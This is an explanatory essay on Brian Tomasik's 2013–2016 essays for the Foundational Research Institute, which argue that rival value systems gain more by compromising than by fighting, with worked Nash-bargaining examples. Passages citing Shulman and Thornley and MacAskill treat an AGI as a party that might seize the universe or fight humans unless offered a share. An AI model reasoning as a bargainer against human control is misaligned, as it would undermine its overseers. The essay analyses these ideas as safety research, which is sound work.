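# The Foundational Research Institute's Case for Compromise Between Value Systems, 2013 to 2016

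## The institute, its authors and the essays

The Foundational Research Institute was a small research group that studied how best to reduce suffering in the long-term future. In 2013 and early 2014 one of its founders, Brian Tomasik, wrote eight essays on cooperation between people whose values differ, and he revised most of them for years afterward. He mainly argued that rivals who want different futures do better by compromising, so that each side gets part of what it wants, than by fighting for full control. In 2017 Caspar Oesterheld, who published through the same institute, proposed that cooperation could extend even to agents in parts of the universe that can never make contact with each other.

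The Foundational Research Institute is now called the Center on Long-Term Risk, and its *Transparency* page dates its founding to July 2013. Volunteers did all the work that year and the institute spent nothing; in 2014 it spent 28,422 US dollars. It began as a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity named after effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out where their money and time do the most good. At the end of 2021 the institute's operations moved to a separate charity in London.

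According to the *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute* on the Timelines site, which Issa Rice first compiled, Tomasik opened a Facebook poll on 11 July 2013 to find a name for an organisation that would research future suffering. The web domain dates from 30 August, and the oldest archived copy of the site from 21 April 2014.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) announced its new name on 6 March 2020. The staff had come to find the old name, the Foundational Research Institute, "confusing and grandiose" for a group of their size. Their strategy had also moved towards risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, the subject of a 2016 paper by two of the institute's authors, David Althaus and Lukas Gloor. They kept the word "suffering" out of the new name because academics tended to associate it with direct charity. As a result of the change, the institute's essays from 2013 now appear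 under a name it adopted in 2020.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Our Mission* (2016), a snapshot of the old mission page, gives the clearest statement of the institute's aim in its earlier years. In it, Gloor describes a search for "effective, robust and cooperative strategies" against dystopian futures. So cooperation was part of the official programme, and Tomasik had worked out the reasons for it in the essays.

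Tomasik, who was not an academic, earned a computer science degree from Swarthmore College in 2009 and then spent four years at Microsoft working on the relevance of Bing's search results, according to the short biography on his site *Brian Tomasik*. He had been posting essays on utilitarianism since 2006. The EA Forum's entry *Brian Tomasik* credits him, perhaps more than anyone else, with establishing the field of wild animal welfare. Wild animals are also the main worked example in the essays.

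### A minority view of the future

A value system here is a set of things an agent or group wants for their own sake. Tomasik's is suffering-focused, meaning that it puts preventing suffering ahead of creating happiness or other goods. Suppose a sum of money could either relieve a patient's agony or buy a contented person a holiday. Someone with a suffering-focused view would pay for the patient's treatment, even if the pleasure from the holiday would be somewhat greater than the pain relieved.

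Negative utilitarianism is the strictest version of the suffering-focused view, on which only the reduction of suffering counts. A negative utilitarian would not press a button that created a million blissful lives but also caused one extra toothache, though most people who call themselves suffering-focused probably would. Tomasik's labels vary from essay to essay. He uses "pure negative utilitarians" for people who hold the strict view and "negative-leaning utilitarians" for what seems to be a wider group. His broadest term, "suffering reducers", covers anyone who acts on such a view.

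Negative-leaning utilitarians were few, and Tomasik (2013) wrote in *Expected Value of Shared Information for Competing Agents* that they had "many fewer resources" than utilitarians who care more about pleasure. The two groups agree on a good deal, including wanting factory farming to end, but they disagree about colonising space. In his account, colonising space to create new happy minds is the most powerful way to promote happiness, but negative-leaning utilitarians generally oppose it because more computing power leaves more room for suffering. In *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013), which the Center on Long-Term Risk hosts, he raised the same worry about transhumanists, who want to use technology to take humanity beyond its biological limits. He praised them for thinking ahead but objected that they typically want to spread sentience as widely as possible,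 which he thought would probably lead to "a massive increase in expected suffering". He feared, among other things, that computers could run simulated animals that feel pain, or "suffering subroutines", which are parts of a larger program that are themselves conscious and in distress.

"Expected" is a technical word in that phrase. The expected value of an action is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. Tomasik writes it as

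$$EV(a)=\sum_w V(a\mid w)\,P(w),$$

where $w$ runs over the ways the world might be, $P(w)$ is the probability of each, and $V(a\mid w)$ is the value of action $a$ if the world is that way. A rescue with a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 animals has an expected value of 100 animals saved, although in fact it will save either all of them or none. Likewise, one can hold that colonising space raises expected suffering and also think that many colonised futures would be kind ones. A small chance of something vast and terrible is enough.

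Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, made the size of each camp a pressing matter. AGI means AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work. Tomasik had worked on programs that rank search results; an AGI could do that job and also design its successor, run a company or plan a war. In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), he wrote that "whoever builds the first AI can take over the world". He also thought governments would probably end up in control of the work, since no competent military would leave it in private hands indefinitely. A volunteer project with no budget could not compete to build the first AGI.

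The prize is what Tomasik calls the future light cone, the region of the universe that agents starting from Earth could ever affect. Nothing travels faster than light, so a signal that left Earth in 2013 for a star 100 light-years away cannot arrive before 2113, and some galaxies are receding so fast that no signal sent now will ever reach them. The reachable region is still enormous. Tomasik mostly thinks in terms of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, which he estimates has about 200 trillion stars.

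The practical problem was how a few people with unusual priorities should act when others, with more money and mostly different hopes, were likely to decide the outcome.

### Two borrowed terms

For an answer Tomasik went to economics and game theory, and two terms from there turn up constantly.

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. If a colleague who is always cold by the window swaps desks with one who is always hot by the radiator, both gain and nobody else in the office loses. Tomasik sometimes uses "positive-sum" loosely, as if it meant the same thing, but a change can increase the total while hurting somebody. He is more careful in *Possible Ways to Promote Compromise* (2013), where he expects democracy to be a Pareto improvement *ex ante*, in the expected value each party sees before anyone knows who would have won without it.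 For the outcome after the fact, he claims only that the citizens gain more than the would-be autocrats lose. Similarly, house insurance can be a good deal for everyone when they sign, but a loss in hindsight for an owner whose house never burns.

A prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In the standard story, the police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent (cooperate) or inform on the other (defect). If both stay silent, each serves one year. If both inform, each serves two. If only one informs, he goes free and the other serves three. Informing shortens a suspect's sentence by a year in either case, so two sensible suspects both inform, and each serves two years instead of the one they would have served if both had stayed silent.

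### Eight essays and their dates

Tomasik began all eight essays within eleven months, two of them before the institute existed. In February 2013 he started *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?*, about how nuclear war, engineered pandemics and similar disasters would affect the chances of a cooperative future if humanity survived them. The essay on shared information followed in June and covers when research helps its author and when it mostly helps rivals who read it. That essay is on Tomasik's own website, and the Center on Long-Term Risk hosts the other seven.

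Tomasik (2013) published the central piece, *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, in the month the institute was founded. It sets out the basic model of a contest for the future and the ways rivals might divide it instead. The autumn essay on promoting compromise lists measures ranging from liberal education to arms-control inspections. In the essay on differential intellectual progress, he looks for ways to make wisdom grow faster than dangerous technology. The December essay is about governments racing each other to AGI. Two more essays followed in January 2014. *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation* (2014) gives a deliberately rough estimate of how much suffering a year of work on cooperation might prevent, and *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014) argues for helping groups with other values when doing so requires little sacrifice.

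| Essay | First written | Last update |
|---|---|---|
| *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* | 24 February 2013 | 4 December 2017 |
| *Expected Value of Shared Information for Competing Agents* | 4 June 2013 | 17 October 2013 (last nontrivial change) |
| *Gains from Trade through Compromise* | 26 July 2013 | 18 February 2018 |
| *Possible Ways to Promote Compromise* | autumn 2013 | 5 February 2016 |
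| *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* | 23 October 2013 | 21 December 2015 |
| *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* | 5 December 2013 | 29 February 2016 |
| *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation* | 3 January 2014 | 7 June 2016 |
| *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* | 16 January 2014 | 17 October 2017 |

The right-hand column matters because more than four and a half years separate the first version of *Gains from Trade* from the last, and Tomasik gives no dates for the changes in between. An undated sentence in it could come from any time between July 2013 and February 2018. His revisions occasionally left inconsistencies. In the summary he still promises ideas for encouraging compromise among nations and individuals, but the section under that heading now only refers readers to *Possible Ways to Promote Compromise*, presumably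 because he moved the material there.

*Reasons to Be Nice* has the most misleading date. It is dated 2014 and contains a section on cooperating with similar reasoners elsewhere in the multiverse. Oesterheld wrote that section himself and cites his own 2017 paper in it, so it does not show that the institute held his idea three years before he published it. The essay on differential progress has a milder version of the same problem. Tomasik first wrote it in October 2013, but he refers in it to a chapter of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which came out in 2014.

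When he changed his mind about part of the essay on catastrophic risks, he kept the original summary and added a note, dated 20 July 2015, saying he was "less hopeful" than before about one of the essay's conclusions.

Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography dates Tomasik's *Reasons to be nice to other value systems* to 29 August 2015, more than a year and a half after the first version and more than two years before the last. Tessa reposted only the opening of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum and explained that Tomasik disliked crossposting because it made updating harder.

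Oesterheld's paper appeared on 10 August 2017. Five of the eight essays had their last listed update by June 2016, so they could not have drawn on the published paper. The other three (on catastrophic risks, gains from trade and being nice) all changed after it appeared. The essay on shared information is the safest source for Tomasik's thinking in 2013, because he left it essentially unchanged after October of that year.

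### Whose ideas they were

In the acknowledgements to the central essay, *Gains from Trade*, Tomasik traces it to a discussion with Lucius Caviola, a psychologist active in effective altruism. He writes that it "draws heavily from the ideas of Carl Shulman", a researcher on the long-term future and the risks of advanced AI. He also names as influences writings by Jonah Sinick, a mathematician and blogger, and Paul Christiano, later well known for his work on AI safety. An email from Stafforini prompted the section on why people who disagree about facts should move towards each other's beliefs.

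The acknowledgement is general, so it is hard to say exactly how much belongs to Shulman. The essay on catastrophic risks also cites him on whether civilisation could recover from nuclear war, and the one on differential progress cites him for proposals for forecasting tournaments and "science courts". In *Gains from Trade*, Tomasik credits him with pointing out that risk aversion encourages cooperation. A risk-averse person prefers a certain result to a gamble with the same expected value, and would take 50 dollars over a coin toss for 100.

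## Why a compromise can be worth more than an even chance of winning

Tomasik bases the argument of *Gains from Trade* on an imagined contest between two ideologies that dominate the future. Deep ecologists want to keep Earth's ecosystems as they are, including the pain animals suffer in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that pain drastically, even if that eliminates most wild habitats. The two sides are racing to build the first AGI, and the winner can enforce its values throughout the light cone. They are equally strong, so each has a 50% chance of winning.

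He scores the outcomes for each side from 0 for total defeat to 100 for total victory. The expected value of fighting is then the same for both:

$$0.5\times 100+0.5\times 0=50.$$

This pair of 50s is the disagreement point, meaning what each party can expect if they reach no agreement.

The welfarists offer to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, choosing the ones the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the big animals can do without. They would keep some copies of everything for diversity, and add robot animals and computer simulations of wildlife that leave out the pain. Tomasik guesses that the ecologists would find this about 60% as good as winning outright, and he gives the welfarists 60 points as well. By agreeing, each side gets a certain 60 points instead of a gamble worth 50. The 10-point difference is its gains from trade.

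A score of 60 is a statement about gambles. It means that the ecologists would be indifferent between the deal and a lottery ticket with a 60% chance of total victory. Once someone grants the scores, the conclusion follows at once, since anything as good as a 60% chance of victory beats a 50% chance. So the argument depends almost entirely on whether such a deal exists. If one side wins with probability $p$, a deal that scores $a$ for that side and $b$ for the other beats fighting for both of them when

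$$a>100p \quad\text{and}\quad b>100(1-p).$$

Adding the two conditions gives $a+b>100$. In the wildlife deal, the scores add up to 120, and both sides would still prefer the deal to fighting at any odds closer than 60 to 40.

The scores are guesses, and they leave out the losses from the fight itself. Counting those losses would make the deal look better. The scores also assume that both sides keep their word, so they may overstate the deal's value. Tomasik says in a footnote that robot animals would probably suffer to some degree, and that some nature lovers would refuse them. He cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote that he was glad to know there were predators in his woods even if he never saw them, and that "robot beasties" would satisfy him less. If all ecologists felt like Dennett, the welfarists would have to leave more real animals alone to reach the same score.

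### What bends the frontier

Suppose a graph shows the welfarists' score along the bottom and the ecologists' score up the side. Fighting at different odds gives a straight line from one side's total victory to the other's: at 80 to 20 in the ecologists' favour, they expect 80 and the welfarists 20. The best available deals form a second line, the frontier, and compromise pays wherever the frontier lies outside the straight line. For illustration Tomasik uses the curve

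$$E=100-\frac{W^2}{100},$$

where $E$ is the ecologists' score and $W$ the welfarists'. Raising the welfarists from 0 to 10 costs the ecologists a single point, but raising them from 90 to 100 costs 19. When the welfarists have 60, the ecologists have 64, slightly better than in the story.

The bulge in the wildlife case comes from each side giving up what it values least. The ecologists keep only 40% of the suffering animals but about 60% of the value, because the losses fall mostly on termites and cockroaches. The welfarists get 60 points for removing 60% of the animals, so on these numbers the whole gain comes from the ecologists valuing some animals more than others. There would be much less room for a deal with a deep ecologist who valued every beetle as highly as every elephant.

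In Tomasik's other example of this kind, a robotics company trains its machines with a very effective algorithm that also makes them suffer. Robot welfarists campaign for a ban. After a long fight in the legislature, the two sides agree that the company may use the algorithm only where it can show an ethics committee a clear need. The company keeps the uses that matter most to its business, and most of the suffering stops.

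Factions can also gain from compromise when they want different resources. Tomasik imagines a race between paperclip maximisers and "eudaimonia maximizers", who want as many flourishing minds as possible. The paperclip maximisers need planets for the iron and carbon to make steel, while their rivals need stars to power simulated minds.

The numbers in this illustration are not from his essay. Suppose there are 100 planets and 100 stars. The paperclip maximisers prefer planets and their rivals prefer stars, and each faction values its preferred kind at 3 and the other kind at 1. Whoever wins everything gets 300 + 100 = 400, so an even fight is worth 200 to each. If the paperclip maximisers take all the planets and their rivals take all the stars, each gets 300. If they instead split both kinds equally, each gets 50 planets and 50 stars, worth 150 + 50 = 200, the same as the fight. Certainty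 adds nothing in this example, and the whole gain comes from swapping. Starting from the equal split, each exchange of a star for a planet leaves both factions 2 better off, and they can make 50 such exchanges.

Tomasik gives the general principle for factions that are risk-neutral, meaning that they judge a gamble purely by the average amount of resources it brings. For them, a chance $p$ of winning resources $R$ is worth the same as a certain fraction $p$ of those resources:

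$$p\,U(R)=U(pR).$$

We can therefore treat each faction as if it already owned a miniature light cone, sized in proportion to its odds of winning, and ask what it would trade. Weak factions can gain from trading too. With only a 25% chance of winning, the star-lovers would notionally start with 25 planets and 25 stars, worth 100 to them. Swapping their planets for stars would raise that to 150, and would raise the paperclip maximisers' total from 300 to 350.

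Diminishing returns can favour a deal even when there is only one resource to divide. If the first few galaxies matter much more to a faction than the last few, a guaranteed share can be worth more to it than a chance of the whole. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on work that was mostly Shulman's, Salamon compared flipping a coin for the whole universe with a guaranteed 50/50 split, and found gains from trade in the split. Tomasik likens the benefit to insurance and points out that one risk-averse party is often enough. An insurance company is nearly indifferent to a loss of a few thousand dollars, but its customers are not, so both benefit from the policy.

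How much an agent would demand in return for keeping the peace can depend heavily on its attitude to risk. The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill give a numerical example in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. A risk-neutral AI with an even chance of seizing the universe would want more than half of it in return for not trying. But an AI whose utility is $1-e^{-0.01w}$, where $w$ is its wealth in dollars, would choose a 51% chance of 394 dollars over a 50% chance of the universe.

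### Egoists, negative utilitarians and pollution

Tomasik expects that satisfying some value systems would take very few resources. He thinks many egoists would be content with one immortal copy of themselves, or perhaps five or ten as backups. If ten billion people had equal chances of winning the light cone, each egoist's chance would be one in ten billion. Under a compromise that gave her the copy, her chance of getting nearly everything she wanted would be about the chance that the compromise held. Giving each of the ten billion people a whole star would use up one in 20,000 of the stars in the Virgo Supercluster, by his estimate of 200 trillion. He suggests that egoists might bargain as a group, much as employees get a group insurance plan, to avoid billions of separate deals. Satisfying people who just want humanity to survive should also take few resources.

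He puts negative utilitarians in the same category. They want some computing power to work out how to reduce suffering, but they are "not trying to fill the cosmos with anything in particular". This is only half convincing, because it describes what negative utilitarians would build, and they care mostly about what everyone else builds. A negative utilitarian with a research institute on one planet has gained very little if the other galaxies are full of minds in pain. If suffering grows in proportion to the space that others settle, her concern grows with it and never levels off.

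Tomasik also has a way for her to bargain over that. He compares suffering subroutines to pollution. Their owners don't want to cause suffering, but it is a by-product of useful computation, as smoke is a by-product of a factory. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013), the present-day systems that might count as slightly conscious include automated news reporting and stock trading, which nobody runs for the sake of what the program feels.

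The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people can often settle a dispute over pollution by bargaining, provided that bargaining costs little and the parties' rights are clear. Fishermen downstream can pay a factory to filter its waste if a clean river is worth more to them than the filter costs the owner. Similarly, Tomasik writes, negative utilitarians might get other factions to use algorithms that do not suffer, "even if they're slightly costlier". In return, they would give up the stars and planets that they had some chance of winning.

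In an invented example, there are 100 stars and the negative utilitarians have a 10% chance of winning. Nothing suffers if they win, but if their risk-neutral rival wins, it runs painful programs on every star. Fighting therefore leads to an expected 90 stars' worth of suffering and gives the rival an expected 90 stars' worth of output.

Suppose painless programs are 5% less productive. The negative utilitarians can give up their whole claim if the rival uses painless programs everywhere. The rival gets 95 instead of 90, and suffering falls from 90 to zero. If painless programs are 15% less productive, the same deal would leave the rival with 85, so it would refuse. But it would agree to use them on 60 stars, since its output would then be 40 + 51 = 91, and suffering would still fall by more than half, from 90 to 40. A small group with little to offer can gain a great deal if its rivals hardly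 care about what it wants changed, which helps explain why Tomasik says that a future without compromise could be many times worse than one with it.

The concessions needed to reduce suffering may not always be small, however. *What Are Suffering Subroutines*, an essay on Tomasik's other website, Reducing Suffering, argues that some ways of designing computers probably involve fewer suffering subroutines than others, but that eliminating suffering from simple processes altogether "seems impossible, unless you dispense with computation altogether". The essay leaves open whether such simple processes matter morally. Anyone who is sure that they do has much less to gain from a Coasean bargain than someone who worries mainly about complex, animal-like minds.

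The argument for compromise doesn't require the parties to respect each other's goals. Tomasik has fears about colonising space, but he is willing to let others do it because they care about it so much. He hopes that in return they will maintain safeguards against suffering.

### Where there is nothing to gain

Two factions with exactly opposite values have nothing to gain from a compromise except avoiding the losses from fighting. Tomasik represents a value system as a list of weights on things such as happiness, knowledge and the number of paperclips. A change in the world is scored by multiplying each weight by the amount of the change and adding up the results. If two factions have the same weights with opposite signs, any change that one scores at +5 the other scores at −5, so no change can help both.

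Two factions are rarely opposed on everything, because most people care about several things. Tomasik describes a case in which two factions disagree on one issue and agree on another. The faction that cares more about the shared issue can compensate its rival by making concessions on the disputed one. A suffering reducer, for instance, does not object to a paperclip maximiser's paperclips in themselves.

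But he goes too far when he writes that we should generally expect an outward-bending frontier whenever two sets of values are not "complete polar opposites". His fifth footnote describes an exception, in which a paperclip maximiser competes for the same metal with a staple maximiser that has half its power. Neither minds the other's product. A power-weighted compromise gives each party a share in proportion to its chance of winning, so two thirds of the metal would go into paperclips and one third into staples. But if both are risk-neutral, each finds its share exactly as good as the same chance of getting all the metal. The frontier is a straight line because there is only one resource to divide and neither party values some of it more than the rest.

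A small change in the technology can bend it again. If someone invents a staple with room for a paperclip inside, the staple maximiser can make both at once, so the two sides have something to bargain about. Tomasik evidently revised this passage, since the wording differs in the PDF edition of the essay, but the footnote is the same in both versions.

With increasing returns, an even split is worse than the fight. Suppose an agent believes that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, and wants to turn all the matter $M$ in the light cone into one enormous brain. An even chance of everything is worth $M^2/2$ to it, whereas half the matter for certain is worth only

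$$\left(\frac{M}{2}\right)^2=\frac{M^2}{4}.$$

Such an agent would rather gamble than accept an equal share, but it may still accept a larger one. The table compares three ways an agent might value a share of a single resource, again purely for illustration.

| How value depends on the share | Smallest certain share worth an even chance of everything |
|---|---|
| Square root of the share (diminishing returns) | 25% |
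| In proportion to the share (risk-neutral) | 50% |
| Square of the share (increasing returns) | 71% |

Two equally strong factions can both gain from a compromise if the smallest shares they would accept in place of an even chance of winning add up to less than 100%. Two risk-neutral factions, as in the paperclip and staple case, need exactly 100%. A risk-neutral faction and one with increasing returns need 121%, so they fight, or toss a coin to avoid the losses of fighting. A faction with diminishing returns needs so little that it can compromise even with the agent that wants one giant brain. Together they need 96%, which leaves 4% to divide between them.

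### How rare are the awkward agents?

Tomasik thinks that agents with increasing returns are rare, though he adds that "we should be cautious about the possibility". For the point about risk aversion, he links to the abstract of *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, in which Shulman had made a stronger claim. Shulman considered an AGI that was unsure whether it could win a conflict with humans, and argued that very different goals would lead it to be risk-averse about resources, "save for a narrow class of exceptions", so it would prefer a credible offer of cooperation to a fight.

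Few people defend increasing returns, the view that value grows faster than resources. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse call moral views of this kind "very implausible".

Risk-neutral agents are harder to dismiss. A classical utilitarian adds up all the happiness in the world and subtracts the suffering. Twice as many stars can support twice as many happy minds, so she values a guaranteed half of the universe exactly as much as an even chance of the whole. This puts her in the middle row of the table. Tomasik's own side faced rivals like her, who had more resources than it did. The insurance argument gives such a rival no reason to compromise.

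MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on a view that is linear in resources, an ideal society covering the whole Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what was possible. A ceiling on value does not necessarily change this. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations, humanity can make only a tiny difference to the total. Value is nearly linear over such a small range, so people with this view would act as if it were linear. Diminishing returns matter in practice only if the ceiling applies to the difference humanity makes and is low enough for humanity to approach it.

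Most people do not seem to think like this in ordinary life. Salamon cited a finding, which she attributed to Posner, that most people would choose the certainty of a happy life in the United States over a 10% chance of a superhuman existence lasting a googol years (1 followed by 100 zeros). She also considered an agent that wants copies of some genome, up to a maximum of $n$. If $n$ is small, the agent will gladly accept a trillionth of the universe. If $n$ is about as many copies as the universe can hold, it prefers a 10% chance of getting the whole universe. If $n$ is much larger still, she argued, the agent might become cautious again, because it would focus entirely on the slim chance that strange physics gives access to far more resources, and physics experiments do not require a whole universe. This last case is a weak basis for peace, since it requires an agent that bases all its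 plans on a probability as small as $10^{-20}$.

Tomasik is probably right that few agents would prefer a gamble to a compromise. But some would be indifferent, including followers of a leading theory in his own intellectual circle. A suffering reducer who wants something from them has to offer a trade or ask for a concession that barely affects their own goals.

### Which values can trade

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse take up the problem Tomasik wrote about in 2013. They ask whether groups with different moral views could trade to reach a future that each would consider close to the best possible. Their list of reasons to trade overlaps with Tomasik's but is longer. Groups may want different resources or have different attitudes to risk. They may also care about different places, with some attached to our solar system and others indifferent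 to location. Some may want goods soon, while others do not mind waiting.

Their most hopeful example combines several of these differences. People with fairly conventional ideas of a good future get the Milky Way, and a smaller group of total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, gets the billions of other galaxies. Both groups end up with nearly everything they wanted.

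MacAskill and Moorhouse call two views "resource-compatible" if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both, as in the staple example. Someone who cares only about bliss and someone who cares mainly about wisdom might create a single society of blissful, wise beings. Each would get far more from this "hybrid good" than from dividing the resources and pursuing their goals separately.

They are much less hopeful about compromise between two views that are both linear in resources and give the distant future as much weight as the present. Each view probably considers one very particular arrangement of matter best, and a mixture of the two is likely to be poor by both standards. Similar values can even make trade harder. In their example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie has more to gain from trading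 with Claudia than with Bob, because no act of worship serves both gods.

A negative utilitarian and a classical utilitarian are better placed to compromise than Annie and Bob, though they have no more in common. The classical utilitarian already counts suffering as a loss, so she gives up little by agreeing to avoid it, and the negative utilitarian has no competing plan for using the stars. But they disagree about whether anyone should settle the stars at all, and they cannot both get their way on that. As Tomasik recognised in his own case, the suffering reducer would have to accept settlement and ask for safeguards in return.

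Wealth complicates his picture of egoists who settle for one copy. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people in a very rich future to spend most of their resources on whatever they tire of most slowly, which need not be altruistic. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or collect galaxies for their own sake. If a person's utility is $f(x)+y$, with diminishing returns to $x$ but not to $y$, she mainly wants $x$ while she is poor, and once she is rich, nearly all her further demands are for $y$. So people might be easy to satisfy if they bargained now but insatiable if they waited until they had met their ordinary wants.

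MacAskill and Moorhouse add that groups able to bargain can also make threats, a danger that is most serious for suffering reducers. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob pays her. In a footnote to *Convergence and Compromise*, they suppose that 1% of all resources goes into carrying out such threats. This would lower the value of the future by about two percentage points for a classical utilitarian who gives good and bad equal weight, but would make the whole future worse than nothing for someone who gives the bad 100 times as much weight as the good.

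Tomasik's scale from 0 to 100 puts losing the race at 0, so it cannot represent an outcome worse than losing. For the animal welfarists, losing meant that nature would go on as before, but a rival who learned what they feared could threaten to create far more suffering than nature ever had.

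## How the gains would be divided, and why power decides

Two factions can both prefer compromise to fighting and still disagree about which compromise to make. In the wildlife case, many deals are better for both sides than fighting, but along the frontier, anything that helps the ecologists hurts the welfarists. Tomasik discusses this problem in an appendix to *Gains from Trade* called "Dividing the compromise pie". The PDF edition's links to the appendix lead to an older website, Utilitarian Essays, so it was probably not one of his last additions.

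### Power sets the starting point

Game theorists call a division an imputation if it gives every party at least what it expects from fighting. The ecologists, with an 80% chance of winning, would turn down anything below 80, and the welfarists, with a 20% chance, would have to consider anything above 20.

Tomasik thinks each side's odds of winning are roughly proportional to its financial, political, cultural and technological resources and its potential to grow. He notes that the political scientist James Fearon reached a similar view about states that negotiate to avoid a war. More supporters help a faction only if they raise its chance of winning, and a better cause doesn't help at all. Tomasik admits that this conflicts with the common feeling that everyone deserves an equal say, but he writes that compromises are "necessarily weighted by power" and that "there seems no way around it".

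A suffering reducer can still count every animal equally in her own values. But wild animals have no chance of winning a race to AGI, so they get only what their human advocates obtain for them in the bargain. If those advocates have a 20% chance of winning, they start with a claim to 20 points, no matter how many animals are suffering.

A faction's power can change, so it matters when it bargains. Tomasik compares a young movement to a start-up deciding whether to sell now or hold out for a higher price. The discount-voucher company Groupon refused a 5.75 billion dollar offer from Google in 2010, and by 2012 its market value had fallen below the offer. Tomasik still leaned towards holding out. The movement to reduce wild-animal suffering was small, but he thought it could grow a lot, so he "wouldn't make early compromises for too little in concessions". Elsewhere in the essay he predicts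 that concern for animals will increase dramatically in the coming decades, and says that moral beliefs, unlike the stock market, do not follow a random walk.

The smallest settlement a risk-neutral movement should accept depends on its expected chance of winning. Suppose it would have a 5% chance of winning today, but is equally likely to grow to a 25% chance or shrink to 1%. Its expected chance is 13%, so it should hold out for at least 13 points rather than 5. But a rival who makes the same forecast should be willing to concede that much now. Waiting for a better offer makes sense mainly if the rival underrates the movement, which a well-informed rival wouldn't do if moral change is as predictable as Tomasik thought.

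### The Nash bargaining solution

To choose one deal from the range, Tomasik uses the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. It is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. If $W$ and $E$ are the welfarists' and ecologists' scores, and $d_W$ and $d_E$ are what they expect from fighting, the quantity to maximise is

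$$(W-d_W)(E-d_E).$$

The product is zero if either side gains nothing, so the rule never gives one side all the benefit when both could have some. Multiplying also avoids comparing one side's points with the other's. If the welfarists scored everything out of 200 instead of 100, every product would double and the same deal would still win. Adding the gains would favour whichever side used the bigger scale.

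Nash derived the rule from conditions that he thought a reasonable division should meet. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) lists them. One is that the order of the parties should not affect the result. Another is that the chosen deal should stay the same if some of the rejected deals become unavailable.

Tomasik's main example gives the ecologists an 80% chance of winning and the welfarists 20%. On the curve $E=100-W^2/100$, the product is

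$$(W-20)\left(20-\frac{W^2}{100}\right).$$

The welfarists need at least 20 points and the ecologists at least 80, which limits $W$ to between 20 and 44.7. Tomasik tries values of $W$ in steps of 2 and multiplies the two sides' gains over those minimums. The product is 110 when $W$ is 30, 117.12 when it is 32, 118.16 when it is 34 and 112.64 when it is 36. He chooses the largest product, which gives the welfarists about 34 points and the ecologists about 88.

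Calculus gives a more exact answer. At the maximum, the derivative of the product is zero:

$$20-\frac{W^2}{100}-\frac{W(W-20)}{50}=0,$$

which simplifies to

$$3W^2-40W-2000=0.$$

The positive solution is $W=33.3$, which gives $E=88.9$. The welfarists gain 13.3 points and the ecologists 8.9.

Tomasik graphs the 50–50 case but does not calculate the solution. When both sides expect 50 from fighting, the equation becomes $3W^2-100W-5000=0$, so $W$ is about 60.8 and $E$ about 63.1. Both sides do slightly better than the 60 each got in his story, because the original deal lies just inside the frontier.

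The table adds a case in which the welfarists are the stronger side.

| Chance of winning (welfarists–ecologists) | Nash solution (welfarists, ecologists) | Welfarists' gain | Ecologists' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–80 | 33.3, 88.9 | 13.3 (67%) | 8.9 (11%) |
| 50–50 | 60.8, 63.1 | 10.8 (22%) | 13.1 (26%) |
| 80–20 | 84.8, 28.1 | 4.8 (6%) | 8.1 (41%) |

The weaker side gains proportionally more in both unequal contests, but how much more depends on the shape of the frontier. Welfarists who start with 20 points gain 67%, while ecologists who start with 20 gain only 41%. The ecologists could raise the score of weak welfarists by up to 24.7 points before fighting became the better option for the ecologists, but the welfarists could raise the score of weak ecologists by only 16 before reaching the same limit.

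A well-known alternative, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) notes that the Nash solution tends to react more strongly when one player has a bargaining advantage. In Tomasik's 80–20 case, the choice between the two solutions makes little difference, since the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives 33.5 and 88.8.

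How power enters the formula matters much more. Tomasik counts it once, in the disagreement point. Other models also use each side's bargaining strength as an exponent on its gain, as *Collaborative Charging Scheduling via Balanced Bounding Box Methods* (2025) does for two companies. In the 80–20 case, exponents of 0.2 for the welfarists and 0.8 for the ecologists would count the ecologists' strength twice, giving the welfarists only 26.2 and the ecologists 93.1.

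The two sides may not settle on the Nash solution. Tomasik points out that every deal in his table is a Nash equilibrium, so neither side can do better by changing only its own demand. If the ecologists insist on 95.16, the welfarists can accept the 22 this leaves them, or ask for more and go back to fighting, which is worth 20 to them.

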